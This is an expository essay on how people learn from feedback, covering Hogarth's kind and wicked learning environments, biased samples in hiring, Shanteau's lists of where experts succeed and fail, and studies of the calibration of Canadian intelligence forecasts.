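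Someone trying to work out a rule may benefit more from uninterrupted time to think about feedback than from getting it quickly. Maddox, Ashby and colleagues (2004), in *Disrupting feedback processing interferes with rule-based but not information-integration category learning*, had some participants start a memory task almost immediately after feedback, which left them little time to think about it. This impaired their rule-based learning but not information-integration learning. Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delaying feedback can also harm rule-based learning, but only when the task puts a heavy load on working memory.

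### Tracing results back to decisions

Longer delays cause a different problem, because other things happen in the meantime. John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, showed this in 1989 with a board game about selling beer. Four players run a supply chain, as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and brewery. Each week they order from the next player up the chain, and the beer arrives some weeks later. They pay for each case they hold in stock, and twice as much for each case they can't supply. Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game, but only the retailer sees this.

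Teams ran up costs about ten times as high as Sterman's benchmark. Players ordered more when stocks ran low, and more again when the beer didn't appear, paying too little attention to what was already on its way. When it all arrived, they had a glut. The swings grew larger towards the brewery. Afterwards, most players blamed erratic customers, although demand had changed only once.

A simulated week lasts a minute or two, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. A player's large surplus of beer is the result of several earlier orders combined with the reactions of three other people. The experiment shows how hard it is to work out a system's structure from inside it. It is weaker evidence about learning, because a single game gives players little chance to try again.

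Many professionals face the same problem. Larrick and Feiler point out that emergency doctors see what happens to a patient in the first few hours but not in the following months. Even if they did, the later results would also depend on other doctors' treatment and on the patient's behaviour. Feedback also often mixes information about how a task works with information about how well the person is doing, as Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues note in *Learning to make decisions* (1989). A manager who raises prices and sees profits grow has evidence that she is doing well, but can't tell from this whether a different price would have been better.

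### Weather forecasters and physicians

Psychologists often illustrate the value of feedback by comparing meteorologists with physicians. In a 1977 study by Murphy and Winkler, American meteorologists were almost perfectly calibrated. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. In a 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, nine physicians estimated the probability of pneumonia in about 1,500 patients with coughs. When they gave a probability of nearly 90%, fewer than a quarter of the patients had the disease.

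Feedback, the usual explanation, probably accounts for part of the gap between forecasters and doctors. Forecasters find out within a day whether it rained, while doctors often don't learn what was wrong with a patient. But the two jobs differ in many other ways, and Wright and colleagues list several. Forecasters state probabilities every working day, whereas doctors seldom have to put a number on a diagnosis. Forecasters start from the output of statistical models. People rely on their forecasts and complain about them, which gives forecasters a reason to improve. Their forecasts also don't affect the rain, while a doctor's diagnosis leads to treatment, which changes what happens next.

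The models can't explain all of the forecasters' success, because Murphy and Brown found in 1985 that forecasters predicted some categories of weather more accurately than the statistical techniques available to them. But two further differences could make the doctors look worse than they are. Pneumonia is rare among people with a cough, and it is easy to overestimate the probability of a rare event. Missing a case of pneumonia is also much worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so some doctors may have raised their estimates out of caution.

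Poor feedback also doesn't easily explain why doctors overestimate the risk of pneumonia. Doctors are most likely to order an X-ray for patients they strongly suspect of having pneumonia, and the result comes back quickly, so they should get their best feedback on the patients whose risk they overestimated most. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give it to some doctors and withhold it from others, with everything else the same.

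### Does feedback have to be rapid?

The weather forecasters show that feedback need not be strictly "rapid" for people to learn from it. They wait up to 24 hours, thousands of times as long as the delays that prevented learning in the laboratory. They can still learn because the forecast and the data behind it are on record, and because everyone agrees on what counts as rain.

Kahneman and Klein say that financiers, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts learn so little from their long-term failures because the feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Any of the three could be responsible, but their effects are hard to separate in ordinary experience because a long delay usually also means fewer cases in a career and more intervening causes.

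Good records can make slow feedback immediate for later learners. Suppose a hospital stores its scans and adds the biopsy results when they arrive, perhaps months later. A trainee can then go through hundreds of old scans in a week, commit to a diagnosis each time and see the answer a second later. However, the record has to preserve the case itself, not just a summary. The neonatal nurses who could detect infections early couldn't at first say which signs they were using, so their notes might well have left those signs out.

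### Outcomes or explanations

Showing people outcomes may also be an inefficient way to teach them. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Todd and Hammond had 72 students predict a number from three features of a drawing. One group saw the right answer after each prediction. A second group instead received information that let them compare the weight they gave each feature with the weight it deserved. The second group did better than the first, and a third group that received both kinds of feedback did no better than the second. In 1973 Hammond, Summers and Deane reported that, among 30 students, those who received both an explanation of the task and the outcome of every trial did worse than those who received only the explanation.

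The lens model equation suggests why. People who already know the right weights can improve only by applying them more consistently. If they adjust their weights after every miss, they are responding mostly to random error, and their consistency (Rs) falls. They may not notice the decline. In a 1977 study by Howson, participants who began to see outcomes after working without feedback became less accurate but believed they had improved.

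Other experiments found the opposite. In 1974, Castellan tested 972 students on a task in which each cue and outcome had only two possible values. Adding information about the cues to the usual outcome feedback made performance worse. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* offers a way to reconcile the results. In three experiments on similar tasks, extra feedback helped if it let people work out whether each cue made a given outcome more or less likely.

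Most of these tasks used meaningless cues, which makes it harder to learn from outcomes. A doctor knows before seeing any patients that a high fever is a bad sign, but a student looking at circles and pointers has no prior knowledge to use. Adelman found in 1977 that when the content of a task suggested the right relationships, people learned as well from outcomes alone as they did from an explanation. When the content suggested the wrong relationships, an explanation was no better than outcomes unless the participants were highly motivated.

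Somebody has to discover an explanation before anyone can teach it, and that requires observing outcomes. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. Medical students don't work out treatments by trial and error, because they can learn from thousands of earlier studies. A person can therefore become skilled in a job where the feedback they get is poor, if the profession has gathered good feedback elsewhere and passes on the results.

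This leaves few strict requirements. Someone, not necessarily the judge, must be able to connect a fair sample of cases with their outcomes, because otherwise nobody can find out which cues work. This follows from logic more than from experiments. The learner must also see enough varied cases and pay attention to them. Speed, completeness and accuracy all help, and a person learning alone without records may depend on them heavily. But the experiments don't show that any of them is essential, except perhaps speed when people can neither put a skill into words nor practise it on stored cases.

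## Kind and wicked learning environments

People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback that is prompt, clear and plentiful. In his 2001 book *Educating Intuition*, Hogarth illustrated this with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Early in the 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital had a reputation for diagnosing typhoid fever in its early stages. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt each patient's tongue before making a prediction. The patients he picked out did develop typhoid, but he was infecting them with his hands. Thomas thought he spread the disease more effectively than Typhoid Mary, the cook who infected the households she worked for.

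In the book, Hogarth defined the two kinds of environment by their feedback. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and links outcomes to the judgments that led to them. In a wicked one, feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) instead asked whether the cases a person learned from (the learning setting) match the cases to which they apply the lesson (the target setting).

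The new definition classifies some cases differently. A teacher who hears, years later, how a random tenth of her pupils turned out gets slow and sparse feedback, but her environment is kind because those pupils are a fair sample. A Londoner gets excellent feedback on the habit of looking right before crossing the road, but the habit is dangerous in Paris, so London is a wicked environment for learning to cross roads in Paris. The typhoid physician's environment is wicked under both definitions. He learned from patients whose tongues he had touched, but he wanted to know which patients already had typhoid.

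### The six cases

Hogarth and colleagues distinguish six ways in which the setting where people learn can compare with the setting where they apply what they learned. In their example, a personnel manager uses a test to choose job candidates. She learns from past applicants and applies the lesson to new ones.

| Case | How the settings compare | Hiring example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | They match exactly | Test scores predict job performance perfectly | Kind |
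| B | They match except for random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly | Kind |
| C | The learning setting lacks some of the target cases | The manager rejects low scorers, so she never sees how they perform | Wicked |
| D | The learning setting includes cases that no longer occur | High scorers have stopped applying, and the manager doesn't know | Wicked |
| E | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | New employees get special help that inflates their performance | Wicked |
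| F | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by physical appearance, which has no bearing on performance | Wicked |

The harm a mismatch does depends on what the manager wants to know. In Case D, the local university has lowered its admission standards, so its graduates no longer include any highly qualified candidates. If a given score still means what it used to, she can judge each applicant as well as before. But she will expect too many good employees from the next batch. In Case C, she can guess how low scorers would perform by extending the pattern she sees among high scorers, but she can't check the guess.

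### Noisy but kind

Case B counts as kind because random errors fall on both sides of the truth and tend to cancel out over many cases. But Hogarth and colleagues accept that someone in a very noisy kind environment may predict worse than someone in a mildly wicked one.

Roulette is an extreme example of a kind environment with no validity. Nobody can predict the next spin of a fair wheel, but past spins are a representative sample of how the wheel behaves. A player who records thousands of them will learn, correctly, that no number is ever due. Kindness is therefore separate from validity. People in a kind environment with no validity learn that they can't predict outcomes, which is useful if they are willing to accept it.

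By the same reasoning, Case F fits oddly in the wicked group. If looks had no bearing on performance in the past and have none now, the two settings match, and a manager with full feedback would learn to ignore looks. A worthless cue is a problem of validity, and it misleads a learner only when something else in the environment hides that it is worthless.

### How a worthless test earns a good record

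Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and that half of the applicants would succeed without help if hired. The manager hires the 100 with the best scores on a test that doesn't predict success, so 50 of them would succeed without help. The company mentors its new employees well, which raises the number to 80. The manager sees 80 successes and 20 failures and concludes that the test works. She never finds out that, of the 900 people she rejected, 450 would have succeeded without help and 720 with mentoring.

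Hogarth had studied this problem with his Chicago colleague Hillel Einhorn long before he used the word "wicked". Their 1978 paper *Confidence in Judgment* cited research in which clinicians' predictions had low or even zero validity, and asked how people could remain confident in such judgments. Einhorn and Hogarth showed that many people never learn that their judgments are poor, unlike Kahneman's army assessors, who stayed confident even after the training school told them how badly their predictions had done.

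They built a formal model that combined the validity of a judgment with other features of the task. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) later summarised the model in a review of the field. One feature is the base rate, the share of all applicants who would succeed. If it is high, almost any way of choosing applicants produces mostly successes. Another is the effect of treatment, such as the mentoring.

A third feature is the selection ratio, the share of applicants the manager hires. Suppose that half of all applicants could do the job, that scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and that they correlate at 0.3. If the manager hires the top half of the scorers, about 60% will succeed. If she hires only the top tenth, about 71% will. The test is equally valid in both cases, but it looks better to a manager who hires a smaller share. Einhorn and Hogarth found that, under a wide range of conditions,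 such features, alone or together, can lead people to become and remain overconfident in poor judgment.

Memory may make matters worse. The 1981 review describes experiments in which people remembered how often something had happened, but not what proportion of the time. To know the proportion, they would also have had to keep track of the times it didn't happen. A manager who remembers 80 good employees, but not how many others there were, can't work out what proportion were good.

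She could learn a little from the 100 people she hired by checking whether the highest scorers among them did better than the rest. If the test were worthless, they wouldn't. But the difference may be small even with a good test, because everyone she hired scored high. If a test correlates at 0.5 with performance across all applicants, the correlation among the top tenth is only about 0.23. In a group of 100, chance alone often produces a correlation of 0.1 in either direction, so the check is weak.

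### Why more data does not help

The manager may hope that the truth will emerge after more years of hiring. Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance/n

Here n is the number of cases. The variance term reflects chance and shrinks as n grows. Bias is the systematic gap between what the sample measures and what the learner wants to know, and n has no effect on it.

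With 100 employees, chance typically moves the observed success rate about 4 percentage points from its long-run value, and with 1,000, about 1.3 points. But that long-run value, 80%, is the success rate of people with mentoring. If the manager takes it as the share of applicants who would succeed on their own, she is wrong by 30 points however many people she hires, and she grows more confident in the wrong number every year. More data would correct her error only if it came from the cases she has been missing. Twenty applicants hired at random and left without mentoring would give her an estimate that is typically off by about 11 points.

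To find out whether the test works, she could hire 20 people at random and mentor them like everyone else. If mentoring accounts for the whole improvement, about 16 should succeed, as many as if she had used the test. If the test accounts for all of it, only about 10 should succeed, so the experiment would leave her with about six fewer successful employees.

Einhorn and Hogarth describe the same dilemma in a restaurant. A waiter believes he can tell who will tip well, and he gives those customers better service. Better service brings bigger tips, so his predictions come true. To test his judgment, he would have to serve some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, which would lose him money if his judgment was right. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understand the dilemma would always choose to run the test.

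### Survivors and hot stoves

Evidence is often misleading even when people, unlike the managers and waiters, have done nothing to distort it. Failed businesses disappear, so a would-be entrepreneur sees mainly the ones that succeeded. This is survivorship bias, an instance of Case C. Journalists add to it when they look for the causes of success by studying only successful companies. They may find that the founders all took bold risks, without learning how many bold founders went bankrupt.

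Mutual funds provide a simple example. Fund companies tend to close funds that perform badly, so past returns calculated only from the remaining funds are too high. Suppose a company has ten funds, and five return 10% while the other five return 0%, for an average of 5%. If the company closes three of the poor performers, the average for the remaining seven is about 7%, although no investor earned any more.

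The hot stove effect, by contrast, makes people too pessimistic. It is named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and never sat on a stove lid again, even a cold one. People avoid options they underestimate, so they don't get the experience that would correct the mistake, as they do when they keep choosing an option they overestimate.

Suppose that a new restaurant serves a good dinner on 70% of nights and that 100 people try it. Thirty have a bad first dinner, conclude that the restaurant is always bad and never return. The other 70 keep coming until they learn its true quality. On average, the 100 diners then believe that the restaurant serves a good dinner 49% of the time, which is too low even though each of them drew a reasonable conclusion from the dinners they ate.

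Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the effect to offer an explanation, other than cautious characters or cultures, of why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and change. A manager who drops a new process after a bad first month gets no more evidence about it, so he will look cautious even if he is not. Risky options are the most likely to be dropped this way, because they more often start with a bad result even when they are good on average.

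In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell extended the theory to people who choose an option less often after a bad experience but don't avoid it completely. The bias towards pessimism remained. Denrell also showed that most learners who update their beliefs by the rules of probability will underestimate an option's value, so better reasoning about one's own experience doesn't fully remove the bias.

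### Wicked problems and ill-structured domains

Wicked learning environments are easily confused with "wicked problems", an older idea. In 1973, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, used that term for public policy questions such as where to build a freeway or how to deal with crime. People disagree about what such a problem is, no test can establish that a solution is correct, and each attempt to solve it permanently changes the situation.

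Diagnosing typhoid, by contrast, is a well-defined problem, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't, and doctors agree on what would settle it. The physician nevertheless faced a wicked learning environment. Policymakers who face a wicked problem will usually have a poor learning environment as well, since they can't repeat the case and may never agree on how it turned out. The poor environment is a consequence of the problem, but Hogarth's term describes only the learning conditions.

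Whether a domain is ill-structured is separate from whether it is kind or wicked. In an ill-structured domain, cases that share a name vary greatly, so general rules are of limited use. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* contrasts quadratic equations, which everyone can solve the same way every time, with heart attacks and business advantages, which differ from case to case. A doctor may still learn about heart attacks in a kind environment if someone tracks what happens to a fair sample of patients. A programmer works in a well-structured domain but will learn little if nobody tells her which of her programs failed.

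The essay also corrects a common misreading of Hogarth. He was writing about how a person learns, which people can often change. For example, a hospital could send its emergency doctors reports on what later happened to their patients. Readers who know the idea only from Kahneman and Klein, or from David Epstein's popular book *Range*, could easily think that each profession is kind or wicked by nature.

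Commoncog suggests that investors may be able to do something similar by keeping a journal of their decisions and the reasons for them. A journal should make it harder to misremember a lucky guess as a shrewd decision, but it can't supply cues that the market doesn't contain. If Kahneman and Klein are right about share prices, an investor who keeps her journal honestly will mainly learn that she has no special skill at picking shares.

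### The same mismatches in machine learning

Machine learning researchers have names for several of these cases. They use the term "selective labels" when past decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A bank knows which of its borrowers repaid their loans, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid theirs. A model trained on the bank's records is therefore in Case C.

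Case D is one example of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers also study predictions that change the outcomes they predict, as in Case E. If the bank charges higher interest to people its model rates as risky, the higher payments will make some of them default.

Hogarth and colleagues note that statisticians and machine learning experts know that results from one sample may not hold elsewhere, and have ways to test for this. The most common is to hide part of the data from the model during training, then check how well the model predicts it. This works well against random error. But if the bank hides a random fifth of its past borrowers, that group also includes only people it chose to lend to, so the model can pass the test and still be badly wrong about everyone else.

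### Simulated experience

If the environment causes an error, a better environment should remove it. *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) compared what people learn from a description of a chance process with what they learn from experience, in this case watching a computer simulate the outcomes one after another.

One of the problems was the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant on a game show picks one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people think it makes no difference. Someone who plays 60 simulated rounds and always switches will win about 40, and can see that switching is better without any theory.

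A working-paper version describes two experiments. In the first, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without simulated experience. In the second, they interpreted a regression analysis (a statistical estimate of how one quantity depends on others) to make investment decisions. In both, even people with little grasp of statistics judged the probabilities accurately after watching simulated outcomes, and many preferred to get the information this way.

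The result suggests that some famous reasoning errors depend on how researchers present a problem. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue more broadly, from a review of experimental methods, that researchers in heuristics and biases largely removed learning from judgment tasks, which may be why those researchers took a gloomier view of human judgment than other psychologists had.

Simulation has had less consistent effects on how people invest. In 2013 Christine Kaufmann, Martin Weber and Emily Haisley reported that people who used a market simulator felt better informed, saw less risk in shares and invested more in them. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff (2024), in *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, tried to reproduce this in four studies with 3,804 people. Some participants first used the simulator, which plotted possible results one by one on a graph.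 Others read a description or used another tool, and a control group received no help. Participants then divided their money between a safe deposit and a risky stock in each of 20 periods.

In the main version of the game, the stock paid more than the deposit on average. People put just over half of their money into the stock whether or not they had used the simulator, and using it didn't change how risky they thought the stock was. It also didn't teach them what to expect. When asked what £100 in the stock would become after five years, people who had used the simulator guessed £272 on average and people who had read the description guessed £228, but the right answer was about £153.

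In a second version, the stock had a 2% chance in each period of losing roughly 70% of its value, which made it a worse investment than the deposit. Here the written description seemed to work best. People who read it after 20 periods of investing put 40% of their money into the stock, while people who used the other tools put in about half.

Lejarraga and colleagues call this second version wicked because people who see only a few periods will probably miss the crash. But it is closer to Case B under the definition Lejarraga helped write nine years earlier, because future periods follow the same odds as the ones an investor has seen. Two in three investors would see no crash in 20 periods, by chance. Only about 2% would see none in 200, so more experience solves this problem, unlike the hiring manager's.

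They could not explain why their results differed so much from the earlier ones. Their participants were broadly similar and received similar pay. Participants made one decision in the earlier experiment and 20 in theirs, but the simulator had no effect even on the first. For now, the evidence that simulation helps people understand probabilities looks stronger than the evidence that it changes their investments. Simulation can improve understanding without changing investments, because how much risk to take depends partly on taste.

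Simulation also has a limit that no experiment can remove, because someone has to decide what to simulate. The rules of the Monty Hall game are known exactly, so the simulated game matches the real one. But the market simulators took their average return from an American share index between 1973 and 2008. Someone who uses one long enough will learn what investing was like in those years, which helps only if future years are similar. Engineers who train an AI system in simulation depend on the same kind of assumption.

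### Recognising a mismatch from the inside

The main difficulty with Hogarth's distinction is that it compares two settings, while the learner usually sees only one. If the test were excellent and the mentoring useless, the manager might have the same record of 80 successes and 20 failures, so she can't tell from the record which situation she is in.

Hogarth and colleagues say that people tend to assume a match by default. This simple assumption is often good enough when a decision needs only a rough answer. They add that even in theory it is unclear how to correct for missing or unrepresentative cases. *Sampling in Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), edited by Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, presents a more hopeful view, emphasizing the statistical tools available for correcting biased samples.

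Each position is right about a different situation. If a pollster knows that young people answer surveys half as often as everyone else, she can count each young person's answer twice. This works because her sample includes some young people and she knows why they are underrepresented. The hiring manager has no low scorers in her sample, so weighting cannot correct for their absence. She would need either new data or an assumption about how they would have performed.

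Learners can still discover many mismatches without seeing the target setting by asking how their cases reached them. Commoncog reproduces a list of questions from Hogarth's 2001 book for people deciding whether to trust an intuition. The questions cover whether they really know their track record, how clear and immediate their feedback was, how much luck mattered, and whether their own actions could have affected the results. The manager could answer the last question because she knows that she rejected 900 people and that the company mentored the rest. She can therefore tell that her evidence is biased, even if she can't tell by how much.

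The typhoid physician was in a harder position. He knew he had touched every patient's tongue, but he did not know that it mattered. To see the mismatch, he needed to know how typhoid spreads, which his own experience could not teach him.

Some changes in the outside world are easier to notice than others. If strong candidates stop applying, the manager can see it in the new test scores before she hires anyone. If the answers to the test have leaked, the scores may look normal but no longer mean the same thing, and she will find out only when the new employees start work. Change doesn't always make an environment wicked. Hogarth and colleagues point out that people can learn a regular cycle, such as the seasons, from experience and apply it to the future.

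The manager also has to decide what counts as a match. New applicants always differ from old ones, perhaps because they are younger or come from different schools, and she has to judge which differences matter. Hogarth and colleagues say that kindness comes in degrees, but they classify environments without measuring how kind they are. In practice it is easier to show that an environment is wicked, by pointing to the missing cases or the action that affects the outcome, than to show that it is kind, because there may be a mismatch that nobody has found yet.

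A more direct check is to collect a few outcomes from the target setting. The New York hospital, for example, could have asked the physician to make his predictions from the doorway.

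## Why expertise belongs to tasks and not to professions

The physician who felt his patients' tongues could have been useless at predicting typhoid and still a good doctor in most other respects. How we rate his judgment therefore depends on which judgments we check, and the same is true of whole professions.

### Shanteau's two lists

In *Competence in experts*, the psychologist James Shanteau (1992) tried to explain why decision researchers and cognitive scientists had reached such different views of experts. He thought both groups were right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had mostly studied experts in static domains, such as physics. In his theory, competence requires domain knowledge, certain psychological traits, cognitive skills, good strategies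 and a suitable task. He thought researchers had neglected the task.

Kahneman and Klein summarise Shanteau's review of the evidence on expert performance. The experts who performed well were livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. Those who performed badly were stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists.

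Shanteau then looked for features of the work that separated the good results from the bad, and came up with ten:

| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they decide about things | they decide about behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
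| the problems are fairly predictable | the problems are less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| the task repeats | each task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| an objective analysis is available | only subjective analysis is available |
| they can break the problem into parts | they can't break the problem into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

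Predictability, repetition and feedback are close to Kahneman and Klein's two conditions. Some of the other features may result from expertise as much as they cause it. People can build a good decision aid only once somebody understands the problem, so a field that improves tends to move from the right-hand column to the left.

### Fractionated expertise

Kahneman and Klein were most interested in the three professions on both lists. They use the term "fractionated expertise" for real skill in some of a profession's tasks and none in others, and they believe it describes most professions.

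Kahneman and Klein's first example is auditors, who may be good with "hard" data such as accounts receivable, the money that customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The two tasks offer different conditions for learning. An auditor can ask a customer whether a debt is real, but people who commit fraud try to hide it, and an auditor who misses it may never find out. Kahneman and Klein's only source for the contrast, however, is a personal communication from Shanteau. Better evidence comes from Smith and Kida's 1991 review of 25 studies of auditors and accountants, as described in Bolger's *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (1995). The auditors showed many of the standard biases, but often less so when they had more experience or were given familiar, everyday tasks.

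Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. Hail is rarer and more local, so forecasters get fewer cases to learn from, and the available data may also contain weaker cues. Either would be enough to make members of the same profession more skilled at one task than another, and we can't tell which is responsible from the difference in accuracy alone.

Psychotherapists get better feedback on their short-term judgments than on their long-term ones. A therapist who makes a remark sees at once whether the patient relaxes, argues or goes quiet, and has thousands of chances to learn what provokes each reaction. But the therapist may never find out whether the patient is well three years later, and a recovery may be due to a new job or a new partner rather than the therapy.

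Kahneman and Klein had different cases in mind when they wrote about fractionation. Klein was thinking of experts who meet an unfamiliar case in a task they do all the time, such as a doctor whose patient fits no known pattern. He regards noticing that a case is strange as a mark of expertise. Kahneman was thinking of experts who use their knowledge for a new purpose. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will sell its products, and then use the same knowledge to judge whether its shares are cheap. The second judgment also depends on what other investors already know, and nothing about the firm will look strange enough to warn the analyst.

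### How confidence spreads between tasks

Good feedback on the short-term task can make the problem worse. Suppose an analyst makes 100 short-term forecasts a year and gets 80 right, and also makes ten five-year forecasts a year that are no better than coin tosses. After five years she has seen the results of 500 short-term forecasts but only the first ten long-term ones. If five of those ten were right, her record is 405 out of 510, or 79%. That record gives her good reason to feel that she understands her field, and it includes too few long-term failures to change her mind.

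Kahneman and Klein suggest that this partly explains why professionals are overconfident about problems in which they have little or no skill. They cite no experiment that gave people feedback on one task and measured their confidence in another. But good evidence shows that experience can raise confidence without raising accuracy. Arkes and Kajdasz (2011), in *Intuitive Theories of Behavior*, describe a 1993 study by Dawson and colleagues in which 198 physicians estimated three measures of a patient's heart function just before inserting a catheter that would reveal the true values. The physicians' confidence had essentially no relation to their accuracy. The more experienced physicians were significantly more confident than their juniors but no more accurate.

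These physicians had regularly received prompt, objective feedback. Arkes and Kajdasz think they learned little from it because they had never had to commit to an estimate before seeing the result. A physician who only reads the result can easily conclude that it was about what she expected. The task would count as having feedback in Shanteau's table, even though the physicians weren't using the feedback to test themselves.

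The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to this kind of overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes could hurt them personally. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually refuse to give judgments outside their own area and know which colleague to ask instead.

### When researchers test the wrong task

A study can also make an expert look bad by testing something the expert doesn't do. Wright and colleagues restate a proposal that Fergus Bolger and George Wright made in 1994, after a review in which six studies showed good performance by experts and nine showed poor performance. They proposed that experts do well only when two things are both high:

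- Ecological validity is how well the test matches the expert's work, including whether the expert can answer in familiar units. It is a property of the study, unlike the validity of an environment, which concerns how well cues predict outcomes.
- Learnability is how far anyone could learn to do the task well, given the data, models and feedback available.

A poor result on a task with low learnability probably means the expert has no skill at it, but if the task has low ecological validity, the expert may have plenty of skill that the researchers missed. Bolger gives an example from chess, where one study found that rated players were no faster than unrated players at noticing a check. The positions had so few pieces that even the unrated players could do it well, so the result doesn't show that chess ratings are meaningless.

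A 2002 study by Wright and colleagues compared life underwriters, who assess the risk of insuring someone's life, with a group of students. Both groups estimated how common various potentially lethal events are and how likely each is to kill the person it happens to. Both ranked the events in roughly the right order but overestimated the numbers. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', though the underwriters did better when they compared events in pairs.

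The researchers concluded that underwriting is not truly learnable. Inferring this from poor performance alone would be circular, but they also had an independent reason. Senior underwriters train juniors to agree with them, and a bad decision may not come to light until a customer dies 20 years into a policy. The study's tasks only partly matched everyday underwriting. The chief underwriter said the essence of his job was judging how lethal an event is, but estimating how many people it kills was unusual even for the experts.

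Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, similarly attribute low competence to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. They also describe a "process–performance paradox", in which professionals have expert knowledge and decide quickly but don't perform better as a result.

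### How far to trust the lists

Shanteau found his ten features by searching among professions whose results he already knew. With ten features and only 18 professions that fell clearly on one side, some of the features would probably have fitted by chance. The features also tend to occur together. Grain inspectors judge static material, repeat the task often and can check their answers, while psychiatrists mostly lack all three, so comparing the two can't show which one matters. Static material may help, but experts can evidently manage without it. Aircraft and weather change constantly, yet test pilots are on the good list and weather forecasters are very well calibrated.

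Predicting a feature's effect before varying it would be more convincing. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes a controlled experiment that did this. The hypothesis was that experts' lead over novices is greatest on moderately structured problems and smallest at either extreme. On a moderately structured problem, experts used fewer but more informative pieces of information than novices and made more accurate judgments. The hypothesis seems to conflict with Shanteau's table, which implies that more structure is always better for experts. Both could be true if very structured problems are easy for everyone, because experts would then perform well, but no better than novices.

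The studies behind the lists also differed in whether they compared experts with novices or with formulas. Some professions might change lists if researchers switched the comparison, but clinical psychologists probably wouldn't. Bolger cites a 1989 review by Garb of more than 50 comparisons between clinical psychologists and novices. The review found that training improved accuracy but experience made almost no difference, and graduate students did as well as people who had practised for years.

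Professions on the good list also have tasks at which their experts may do poorly. In a 1984 study by Gaeth and Shanteau himself, expert soil judges took account of materials irrelevant to the categories they were trying to tell apart. Bolger suggests they may have done so out of habit, because the same materials matter in other common soil analyses. Accountants are also on the good list, but *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that in many public accounting tasks, experience alone is unlikely to produce expert performance.

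The lists suggest useful hypotheses about which tasks to trust, but they are an unreliable guide to professions. Intelligence analysts are the clearest example.

### Canadian intelligence forecasts

Intelligence analysts are on the poor list, and most intelligence organisations don't track how accurate their forecasts are, according to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021). One Canadian unit made tracking possible by attaching numerical probabilities to its forecasts in internal versions of its reports. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) collected 1,514 of these forecasts, which 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between 2005 and 2011. A typical forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside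 the unit determined what had happened.

The analysts' forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074, while always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best forecasters in Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

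The analysts erred mainly by being underconfident. When Mandel and Barnes made the probabilities more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90%, the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They had chosen the adjustment to fit these same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones.

The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the wording was too vague to score clearly. They also left out forecasts in which analysts had used words such as "could" without a number. When they put the first group back with partial scores for the outcomes, the Brier score rose to 0.090. When they treated the second group as 50% forecasts, it rose to 0.097. Vague wording therefore doesn't explain the good result.

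The Canadian forecasts might have been more accurate than those of Tetlock's experts because the questions were easier. Tetlock and Mellers (2014) point out in *Judging political judgment* that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's experts had done worst on questions that often looked five years ahead or more. More than half of the Canadian forecasts were nearly certain and correct, with individual Brier scores of 0 or 0.01. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it hardly varies, rather than in St. Louis, where it does. Mandel and Barnes had experts rate the difficulty of each question, but only afterwards, when hindsight could have influenced the ratings.

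In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the researchers examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013 that used words such as "likely". The analysts were again very well calibrated. The researchers found no evidence that easy topics were the main reason, partly because the analysts did as well on their reports' key judgments as on the rest. This comparison is only weak evidence that the questions were hard, because an important question can still be easy.

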